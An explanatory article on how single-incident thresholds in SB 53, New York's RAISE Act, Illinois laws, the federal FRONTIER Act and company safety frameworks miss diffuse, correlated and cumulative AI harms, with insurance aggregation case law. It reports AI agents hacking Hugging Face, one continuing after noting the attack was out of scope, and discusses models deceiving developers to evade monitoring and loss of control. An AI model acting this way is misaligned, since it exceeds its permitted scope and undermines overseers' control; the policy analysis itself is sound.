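# Diffuse and correlated AI harms that single-incident thresholds miss

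## What is a single-incident threshold, and what can it miss?

A single-incident threshold is a legal or company trigger that applies only if one event causes, or could cause, harm above a set size. That size is usually a number of deaths and serious injuries, or a sum of money. Several laws, bills and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) use such a trigger to separate "catastrophic" risks from ordinary accidents and defects. The trigger does not cover harm that never reaches the set size in any one event, however large the total grows. Since 2024, some legal scholars, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that the worst harms from AI could include harms of this kind.

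California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets a single-incident threshold for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model". The definition also requires that the model do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or escape the control of its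 developer or user.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group whose recommendations SB 53 cites, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. SB 53 uses several thresholds. Computing power and revenue determine which companies have duties, while casualty and damage figures determine which harms most of those duties concern. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The Act lets the company decide whether to halt a release, but its framework must describe how the assessments inform that decision. Any frontier developer must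 also report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days, as a "critical safety incident". The figure of 50 helps determine what the larger companies must assess in advance, but it does not govern every report, since loss of control over a model is reportable once it causes a single death or bodily injury.

Both the number and the word "single" could have been different. An earlier draft of SB 53 that a California Assembly committee analysed in July 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 people. SB 1047, a previous California bill that the governor vetoed, used a threshold of $500 million in damage from "related incidents", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, so several events could reach it together.

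### Why lawmakers count events

The practical reason for using a single-incident threshold is that people can agree on whether an event happened. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), LawAI says a threshold should be a clear, measurable and verifiable bar that tracks the risk in question. An explosion or a cyberattack has a date, a place and a list of victims, which give investigators somewhere to start. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a reviewer can copy a dangerous answer from a chatbot and inspect it, whereas a slow change in a user's confidence or reliance on the chatbot may leave no comparable trace. The cause of a gradual change is also harder to establish. If someone becomes isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed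 to the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because they were isolated, or both.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that incident reporting start with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made it hard for regulators to find the useful reports among the useless ones. It also recommends that agencies review the criteria as reports come in, and it concedes that thresholds favour what people can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk.

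Part of the appeal of a single-incident threshold comes from the word "catastrophe." Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in total. Ord was writing about human extinction and comparable disasters. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise uses "catastrophic" for harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is tens of thousands of times lower but still requires a single event, although there are many more ways to reach 50 casualties without one than there are to reach several million deaths.

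### Diffuse harm

Harm can stay below a single-incident threshold because it is diffuse, correlated but scattered, or cumulative. Diffuse harm consists of many small, unconnected injuries to many people. "Small" describes the size of each event, which may still badly hurt the person it happens to.

Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being seriously injured as a result, perhaps through a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine. The expected number of injuries is 500 a year, ten times the figure of 50 in SB 53. At about 1.4 injuries a day, the total would pass 50 in the sixth week. If the injuries are independent, the yearly total would fall between about 455 and 545 in nineteen years out of twenty. Harm to the population as a whole is close to certain, even though no incident has more than one victim.

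Suppose a weapons attack aided by a frontier model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in a given year and would injure 1,000 people. Its expected toll is ten injuries a year, a fiftieth of the chatbot's, yet it falls within the definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds should rest on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and the chatbot ranks first on that measure. The paper's proposal deals with misuse and the automation of AI research, so applying it to wrong doses is an extrapolation. The paper's summary of SB 53 mentions the 50 people and the billion dollars but leaves out the single-incident qualifier, which is easy to overlook.

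The example does not show that the chatbot does more harm than good. A rate of one in a million is low, and the same chatbot might prevent more dosing errors than it causes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have occurred without it, and anyone who wanted to regulate the 500 injuries would have to do the same. Deleting the word "single" would not bring these injuries under SB 53, since a wrong dose is not weapons assistance, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. Size requirements can also exclude harm from a single incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. This is plainly one incident, but it may involve neither 50 serious casualties nor a billion dollars in damage.

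With those reservations, a single-incident test always misses diffuse harm, because adding users increases the number of injuries without making any one incident larger. A casualty count can capture such harm only with an aggregation rule, a provision for when to add separate losses together. Gomez and colleagues find no such rule in SB 53's framing.

### Correlated failure

In a correlated failure, many things go wrong together because they share a cause, such as one model or one software update. Suppose the chatbot's danger instead comes from a single flaw that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of surfacing in any year and would then injure 50,000 people. As in the diffuse case, the average is 500 injuries a year and each user's risk is one in a million, but no one is injured in ninety-nine years out of a hundred.

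A single-incident test sometimes misses harms that share a cause. If a faulty update goes out one afternoon and harms people within hours, almost anyone would call it one incident. But if the same flaw sits in the products of a thousand companies and the injuries emerge over eighteen months, each company sees its own small accident and may have no reason to compare it with the others. Products can also share a flaw when their suppliers differ. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that models from different developers can share a vulnerability, and that jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards) written for one language model often work on others. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident" on its own, which leaves room for argument about where one incident ends and the next begins.

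### Cumulative harm

Cumulative harm grows because each step adds to earlier steps or changes their effect. Li and colleagues stress that such harm is more than a count of small failures. Repetition can make an answer seem more credible, and details that a person shares for separate tasks can reveal far more when combined. The order of steps matters, and a later step can undo an earlier one.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes an example from earlier research on predictive policing. A program sends more police to a district, the officers there observe more crime, and the program uses their observations to send still more police. This can become a runaway feedback loop even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go, and no single patrol is the harmful event.

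A single-incident test tends to miss cumulative harm until late. In what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, a series of smaller disruptions weakens institutions, markets and public trust until some triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. The collapse would count as an incident, but most of the damage that made it possible would already have happened, and the trigger might be an outside shock in which no AI model played a visible part. If the decline never ends in a collapse, there may be no incident to report. Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with systems analysis, not with measurements of a decline under way. Li and colleagues also note that repeated use of AI is not harmful in itself, since some studies of AI companions found that users felt less lonely after using them.

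### Who bears the cost of diffuse harm

A gap in a reporting rule would matter less if companies paid for the harm their products caused. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argued that they mostly do not pay for this class of harm. Kolt's main example is AI tools that help programmers write software. Researchers had found that when a programmer gives these tools code with bugs in it, they are more likely to produce further code with bugs and security holes. The programmer suffers somewhat, but the most harm falls on the people who later use the software, who never used the tool and have little recourse against its maker. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions, because both are negative externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction and that the producer therefore has little reason to reduce.

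In Kolt's account, three features of the harm make the problem worse. It is indirect, so a victim may struggle to hold the toolmaker liable when a programmer also failed to check the code. It is diffuse, so people who each lose a little find it hard to organise a claim, even when their combined losses are large. And the total may exceed what any one company or insurer could pay. Kolt concludes that AI developers bear only a fraction of the costs they may cause and will underinvest in safety unless the law intervenes.

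This argument is about incentives and does not establish how much harm there is. The case also fits more than one of the patterns above. A thousand different bugs that hurt a thousand different people are diffuse harm, but if the tool copies one security hole into a thousand programs and an attacker exploits it in a week, that is a correlated failure. Kolt gives a reason not to assume that the market or the courts will deal with the harms that a single-incident rule leaves out.

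### The threat models at issue

The debate about thresholds also draws on worries about how AI systems themselves behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses "alignment" to mean the work of making AI fit its intended behaviour, goals and values. A misaligned action goes against what the system's developer or user intended, without anyone having asked for it. If a criminal gets a model to write malicious code, that is misuse rather than misalignment. Großmann cites the recent case in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then recommended continuing because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. Großmann adds that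 an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may cause none.

Three threat models recur in arguments against single-incident thresholds. One is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations fail together because they rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes. Kolt raises this concern about general-purpose models, whose defects are likely to pass into every product built on them.

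Another is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. This cumulative harm concerns both philosophers such as Kasirzadeh and AI governance researchers. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk separate from the sudden kind, and notes that the leading laboratories typically base their capability assessments on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

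The remaining threat model is the accumulation of small misaligned actions. Großmann argues that even a very low failure rate yields many failures when people use a system millions of times. At one misaligned action per million, a system that takes a billion actions a day would produce a thousand misaligned ones. Großmann also argues that failures can spread from one system to others, and that competition may favour systems that deviate in useful ways. The count alone doesn't measure severity, since a thousand misaligned actions might be a thousand needlessly deleted files. Severity depends largely on whether the actions are unrelated slips, which would make them diffuse harm at worst, or whether they push in the same direction and make later ones easier.

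## Which AI laws and company policies use single-incident thresholds?

Three U.S. states have written a single-incident threshold into law, in nearly the same words. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York adopted the wording that March, and Illinois followed in July. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would apply a close variant nationwide. AI companies' safety policies define severe harm at a much higher level and do not always require a single event.

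### The definition in SB 53

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would be large enough, come from a single incident and involve one of three listed kinds of model conduct. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's model must "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the main cause. Both deaths and serious injuries count toward the casualty threshold, but summaries of the Act, including some by the California Legislature's own staff, often shorten it to "50 deaths".

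AGORA's copy of the Act lists three exclusions. Developers do not have to count risk from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). They also do not have to count risk from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

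SB 53's billion-dollar threshold concerns damage to or loss of property, so lost wages might not count. A fall in share value does not count, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If many trading firms relied on the same model and its mistakes set off a market crash, shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and none of those losses would count toward the threshold.

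The definition also applies where SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and where it protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from such a risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them discovered that a chatbot was injuring 500 people a year, one at a time, as in the earlier example, SB 53 would not protect a report about those injuries unless the company had also broken the Act's own disclosure requirements. California's general labour law protects employees who report violations of other statutes and regulations, but a diffuse harm may not violate any.

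### Which incidents developers must report

Frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
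- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of incident that is reportable even if it harmed no one, but the single-incident threshold still applies to it indirectly. A model that routinely hid small errors from its developer would qualify only if this behavior indicated a greater risk of a catastrophe as the Act defines it.

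The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control have no minimum number of victims, but neither would cover the wrong doses in the earlier example. An AI agent's break-in at another company, like the attack on Hugging Face, would not be reportable as a loss of control if it caused no death or bodily injury. It might still be reportable as deception, depending on how the agent responded to its developer's monitoring.

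The category of harm from a catastrophic risk is ambiguous. Suppose a developer foresees an attack that could injure 1,000 people, and the attack happens but injures ten. On one reading, the risk has materialised and the developer must report the harm. On another, a catastrophic risk materialises only when casualties pass 50. An Illinois bill, SB 3261, avoids this ambiguity by repeating the figures of 50 people and a billion dollars in its definition of an incident.

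The contents of a report presuppose a specific event. SB 53 calls for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The New York and Illinois laws and the federal bill call for a date as well. An ongoing harm across a population, with no clear start or end, has no obvious date to enter. Members of the public can also submit reports in California, but the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review them.

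From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the thresholds apply before this aggregation, the total would not include minor failures that nobody had to report, even if there were ten thousand of them.

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (section 22757.14). This review covers the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue that determine which companies the Act applies to. It does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so nobody has to reconsider the threshold of "50 people in a single incident". The Legislature can still amend any part of the Act without waiting for a review.

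The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised lawmakers to provide ways to change "the metrics altogether", as well as the numbers. That advice appeared in a discussion of which developers to regulate, so the section follows it within that scope.

### How the wording narrowed

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, did not begin with a single-incident test. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early version that covered a model's capability to enable any of four harms. One was the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes "mass casualties", without specifying a number. Two others were at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and at least $500 million of damage from a model autonomously doing something that would be criminal if a human did it. The fourth was "other comparably severe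 threats to public safety and security".

That last phrase might have covered some diffuse or cumulative harms, but this would have been hard to argue. The examples before it are all attacks or crimes, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific items it follows. SB 53 has no equivalent phrase.

SB 1047 also defined safety incidents more broadly, according to AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The definition includes a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which can happen without hurting anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he accepted the need for safety protocols but asked for an approach based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

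In the version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, the definition of catastrophic risk required harm to more than 100 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The committee said this "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". However, the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have made it easier to count harm that builds up over several events.

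If an AI agent stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion, a prosecutor could easily call the thefts a scheme. It is much harder to say whether they are a single incident, and courts have long disagreed about similar questions in insurance cases. The July wording would still not have covered the wrong doses, because it too applied only to a short list of "dangerous capabilities".

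Over the summer the Legislature widened the definition in one way and narrowed it in another. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the text of 2 September, gives the casualty figure as 50, down from 100, so the definition covers more events. By 5 September two broader terms had been removed, leaving only "single incident". The committee's second analysis lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to address "opposition concerns". The list includes "narrowing and refining various definitions" but no reason for removing the two terms.

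The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, had argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was "overly expansive and ambiguous" and would let regulators and whistleblowers interpret it subjectively. It objected in particular to including abstract risks such as the evasion of human control. Deleting "course of conduct" is consistent with that complaint, but the Legislature's analysis does not connect the two.

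The same amendments narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to cover only those that cause harm. In July, unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable in itself. So was a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, even if it wasn't shown to increase catastrophic risk. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged someone's "rights in money or property", even if nobody was hurt. These earlier triggers would have given the state more information about failures that had not yet become disasters.

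Lawmakers were probably aware of diffuse harm. The committee's July analysis summarised the *International AI Safety Report*, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from widespread use and reliance, and include labour market disruption and single points of failure. The committee noted that bias, privacy violations and the displacement of workers were already happening, and quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on how persuasive AI could wear away people's shared sense of reality. SB 53's findings mention only "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk, which suggests that lawmakers chose a narrower subject.

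### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). When signed, the act differed from SB 53. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the two laws and gives New York's threshold as a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

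A second bill repealed the whole article containing that definition and replaced it with a text modelled on SB 53. LegiPlex (2026), a legislation tracker, dates the replacement to 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the words "arising from a single incident", and the same exclusions and four critical safety incidents. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

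New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline does little for diffuse harm because it doesn't make more incidents reportable. New York's yearly report may matter more. From 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any changes it recommends to the law. Unlike the yearly review in California's SB 53, officials can use this report to question the definition of catastrophic risk.

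### Illinois

Illinois legislators considered two bills with a single-incident threshold. Governor JB Pritzker signed one of them, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, into law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version the Illinois Senate passed repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and, like New York's law, sets a 72-hour deadline. It also provides for a yearly state report, starting in 2029, that may recommend changes to any part of the Act.

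Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027 but that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. Since a framework is by definition a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, an auditor could approve a developer's compliance without examining any diffuse harm from its products.

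The other bill, SB 3261, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It uses the familiar formula for catastrophic risk but adds a separate category for children. A "child safety incident" occurs when a chatbot's behaviour causes the death or bodily injury of a single minor, and the same behaviour by a human would count as causing that harm intentionally or recklessly. A company with at least $25 million in annual revenue would have to report each such incident if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors.

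This design deals with one kind of diffuse harm without an aggregation rule. Because the threshold is one victim, the state would receive a report of every known injury and could count them itself. The bill keeps the number of reports manageable by limiting which victims and which chatbot behavior it covers. Companies would have to report physical harm but not severe emotional distress, although they would have to assess the risk that a chatbot causes a child such distress.

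SB 3261 also has broader reporting triggers for frontier models than the law that Illinois enacted. Theft or accidental release of a model's weights would be reportable even if no one was injured, and so would a loss of control that demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) shows that the bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February 2026, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) listed no votes on it as of mid-May.

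### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would put the same threshold into federal law. The text dates from July 2026, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill defines catastrophic risk in two parts, (A) and (B), joined by "and". Part (A) repeats California's figures and single-incident requirement but changes the list of model conduct, adding cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear kinds and replacing "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". Part (B) contains only exclusions, which match California's. Neither part covers harm that builds up over many incidents.

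The bill's list of critical safety incidents is much broader than the states' lists. Of its four triggers, only harm from a catastrophic risk requires actual injury or damage. The others are unauthorised access to a model's weights, any "loss of control" of a frontier model, and deception by a model, which again must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "loss of control". If regulators read it broadly, developers might have to report many small misaligned actions, which would give the government a way to notice a pattern. A narrow reading would limit reports to dramatic escapes.

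The bill would go further than the states in checking whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

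This comparison can include small benefits spread over millions of people, but only those risks that meet the single-incident definition. If a medical chatbot prevented 10,000 dosing errors a year and caused 500, an assessor could count the 10,000 and would not have to subtract the 500. The chatbot does more good than harm even with the 500 subtracted, but the same omission could let a model pass when its diffuse harms exceed its benefits.

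Regulators would have limited power to correct the single-incident threshold. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and AI spending that bring a company under the Act, and would have to review them at least every two years. The bill does not authorize the Under Secretary to lower those amounts, and the review does not cover the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds or the requirement that they be met in a single incident.

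A federal law like this could also affect reporting under state laws. California, New York and Illinois allow officials to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Equivalence is judged against the state's own list of critical safety incidents, so a federal rule could qualify without covering any diffuse harm.

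### Company frameworks

The state laws require large developers to set thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they let each company choose the thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had such policies before SB 53 passed. The threshold is usually a capability, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, which the company can test for before any harm occurs. The definition of harm helps determine which capabilities the company tests. Companies revise these policies often, so the date of each version matters.

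OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far higher than SB 53's, but the definition did not require a single event, and "economic damage" is broader than damage to property. The framework still excluded much cumulative harm, because OpenAI tracked a risk only if, among other conditions, its harms would be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow decline that people could still reverse would not qualify. The same version stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI's 2023 framework had included.

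Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, used similar figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It required that an AI model directly cause the harm and that the harm would not have happened without the model, but it did not say that the harm must come from one event. The causation requirement is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, in which many models, companies and governments each contribute a little.

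Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to severe harm but does not specify a number of casualties. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, defined as a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. Of the three policies, this one comes closest to covering harm that accumulates, but the threshold concerns deliberate misuse, not the side effects of ordinary use.

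### The texts compared

| Text | Size of harm | Must it come from one incident? | Triggers that need no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million | No | Includes critical failure of controls |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Unauthorised access to weights; deception of the developer |
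| SB 53 as enacted (in force) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Yes | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (in force January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois (in force January 2027, some duties 2028) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 3261, Illinois (no vote by mid-May 2026) | Same as SB 53, plus injury to a single minor | Yes | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
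| FRONTIER Act, federal (bill of July 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | Capability tests |
| Anthropic policy, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | No, but a model must cause the harm directly | Capability tests |
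| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | "Severe" harm, with no figure | No | Capability tests |

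## When do many losses count as one incident?

Because SB 53 does not define "incident", a court might have to decide whether one cause that harmed many people separately produced one incident or many. Insurers and their customers have fought over the same question for decades, because policies often limit what the insurer pays for each "occurrence" or "event". Many policies also have a deductible, which is the first part of each loss and is paid by the customer.

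Either the insurer or the customer can gain from counting many losses as one event. If a customer suffers a thousand losses that each fall below the deductible, the insurer owes nothing unless they count as one event. If the total is far above the limit, the customer would rather the losses count as many events, because the limit then applies to each one separately. A single-incident threshold resembles a very large deductible, so a developer who wanted to avoid a duty under SB 53 would argue that there were many incidents, and the state would argue that there was one.

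### Counting by cause or by effect

American courts have used two basic tests to count occurrences. The cause test counts the causes of the harm, and the effect test counts the injuries. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices. If the products injured a thousand people, the miscalibration would probably be one occurrence under the cause test, while the injuries would be a thousand occurrences under the effect test.

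Most American courts favour some form of the cause test, but the test does not specify which cause to count. A judge could count the miscalibration, the decision to ship each batch, or each sale. Tracing causes further back usually gives fewer incidents, since one manager's careless policy might explain failures at ten factories.

### The English "unities" test

English law has a more detailed test, which comes from an arbitration over hijacked aircraft. In September 1970 members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked four airliners. They blew up one in Cairo and took the other three to Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan, where they blew them up on 12 September. The aircraft's insurers wanted the losses to count together because they had bought reinsurance, which pays an insurer when its losses from "one event" exceed a set amount.

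In *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances*, the arbitrator, Kerr (1972), held that the destruction of the three aircraft in Jordan was one event. Kerr thought the answer depended on the observer's position and on the "degree of unity in relation to cause, locality, time" and human purpose. If a submarine attacks a convoy, the crew of each sunken ship would see a separate occurrence, while an admiral at headquarters might see a single attack. Kerr took the viewpoint of an informed observer at the airstrip, who would have seen three aircraft, parked close together, blow up within minutes because of one decision. The slight differences in timing did not matter.

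Kerr would not have counted the hijackings as one event, because different people carried them out in places far apart. The group's overall plan did not make them one, since "a plan cannot by itself constitute an event".

Mr Justice Rix developed the test in *Kuwait Airways v Kuwait Insurance*. Iraqi forces captured Kuwait's airport on 2 August 1990 with 15 of the airline's aircraft on the ground. They had flown 14 to Iraq by 8 August and took the last some time later. The dispute involved a $300 million limit on cover for ground risks, according to the case summary in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Kuwait Airways Corporation v. Kuwait Insurance Co. S.A.K* (1996). Rix found one occurrence because the airline had lost all the aircraft on the day of the capture, at one place and through one invasion, to forces that meant to keep them. Their removal over several weeks did not create further events.

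Being in the same place was not enough to make losses count as one incident, however. In a later case about the same invasion, Mr Justice Langley treated a British Airways aircraft at the airport separately from the Kuwaiti fleet, according to CMS's *Aggregation of losses arising out of the invasion of Kuwait*.

English law also limits what can count as an event. According to the summary in HSF Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016), an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, so it cannot be a state of affairs or a series of different negligent acts. The event must also have caused the losses, and the link must not be too remote. Under these principles, the errors of the chatbot that gives 500 people a year a wrong dose would not count as one event, because its small, steady error rate is a state of affairs and the conversations have too little in common.

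### The World Trade Center

The most expensive dispute of this kind followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Silverstein Properties held the lease on the World Trade Center and had insured it for $3.55 billion per occurrence with about two dozen companies. Silverstein argued that the two aircraft had caused two occurrences, which would have entitled it to about $7.1 billion. Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts had to determine what each had agreed to in its binder, a provisional contract.

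In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that three insurers, which provided about 3% of the coverage, owed payment for only one occurrence. Their form treated losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence, and the crashes of two hijacked aircraft clearly fit that definition. For other insurers, the court found the word "occurrence" ambiguous under New York law and left a jury to decide its meaning, according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003).

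Two trials followed in 2004. In the first, the jury decided that the form with the broad definition applied to Swiss Re and several other insurers. The court had already ruled that this form allowed only one payment. In the second, a different jury found two occurrences for nine other insurers. That verdict doubled what the nine owed from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, according to an account on the law firm Proskauer's website, and brought the most Silverstein could recover to $4.65 billion.

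The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006. PropertyCasualty360's *Appeals Court Upholds Different WTC Verdicts* (2006) explains that both could stand because the insurers had issued different binders. $1.1 billion depended on the wording of the contracts, even though nobody disputed that two aircraft had hit two towers.

In *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors*, an English case about reinsurance for the same attacks, the judge, Field (2013), upheld a panel of arbitrators' finding that the two hijackings were separate events. The contracts covered losses "arising out of one event". The aircraft struck 17 minutes apart, but the arbitrators considered the whole period from check-in to the collapse of each tower. People on the two flights and in the two buildings were injured at different times during that period, and the towers "did not stand or fall together".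 The shared plot did not make the attacks one event, for the same reason that Kerr had given about a plan. Field held that the arbitrators had applied the law correctly and were entitled to find two events, but he did not say that this was the only possible answer.

SB 53's phrase "arising from a single incident" is much closer to "arising out of one event" than to "one series of similar causes". If two attacks by one group on one property can be two events, a developer could plausibly argue that injuries in a thousand homes are a thousand incidents, even if the same software flaw caused them all.

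English insurance cases do not bind a California court, which would also consider the purpose of the statute. The court might reason that "incident" should be read broadly in a law about catastrophes. Rix thought a broad description fair in a contract about war risks, but Field was not persuaded by a reinsurer's similar argument about catastrophe cover.

### The EU's rule on recurring incidents

Lawmakers can avoid much of this argument by stating when to add incidents together. The European Union has done so for computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), these firms must report "major" incidents to regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of the following:

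- **Clients and transactions:** more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions by number or value. Effects on important clients, or on more than 30% of the firm's relevant financial counterparts, also count.
- **Duration:** more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions.
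- **Geography:** an impact in at least two EU member states.
- **Cost:** more than €100,000 for the firm.
- **Reputation:** for example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients.
- **Data:** damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.

A malicious intrusion into critical services that may cause data losses is major even if it passes none of the other thresholds.

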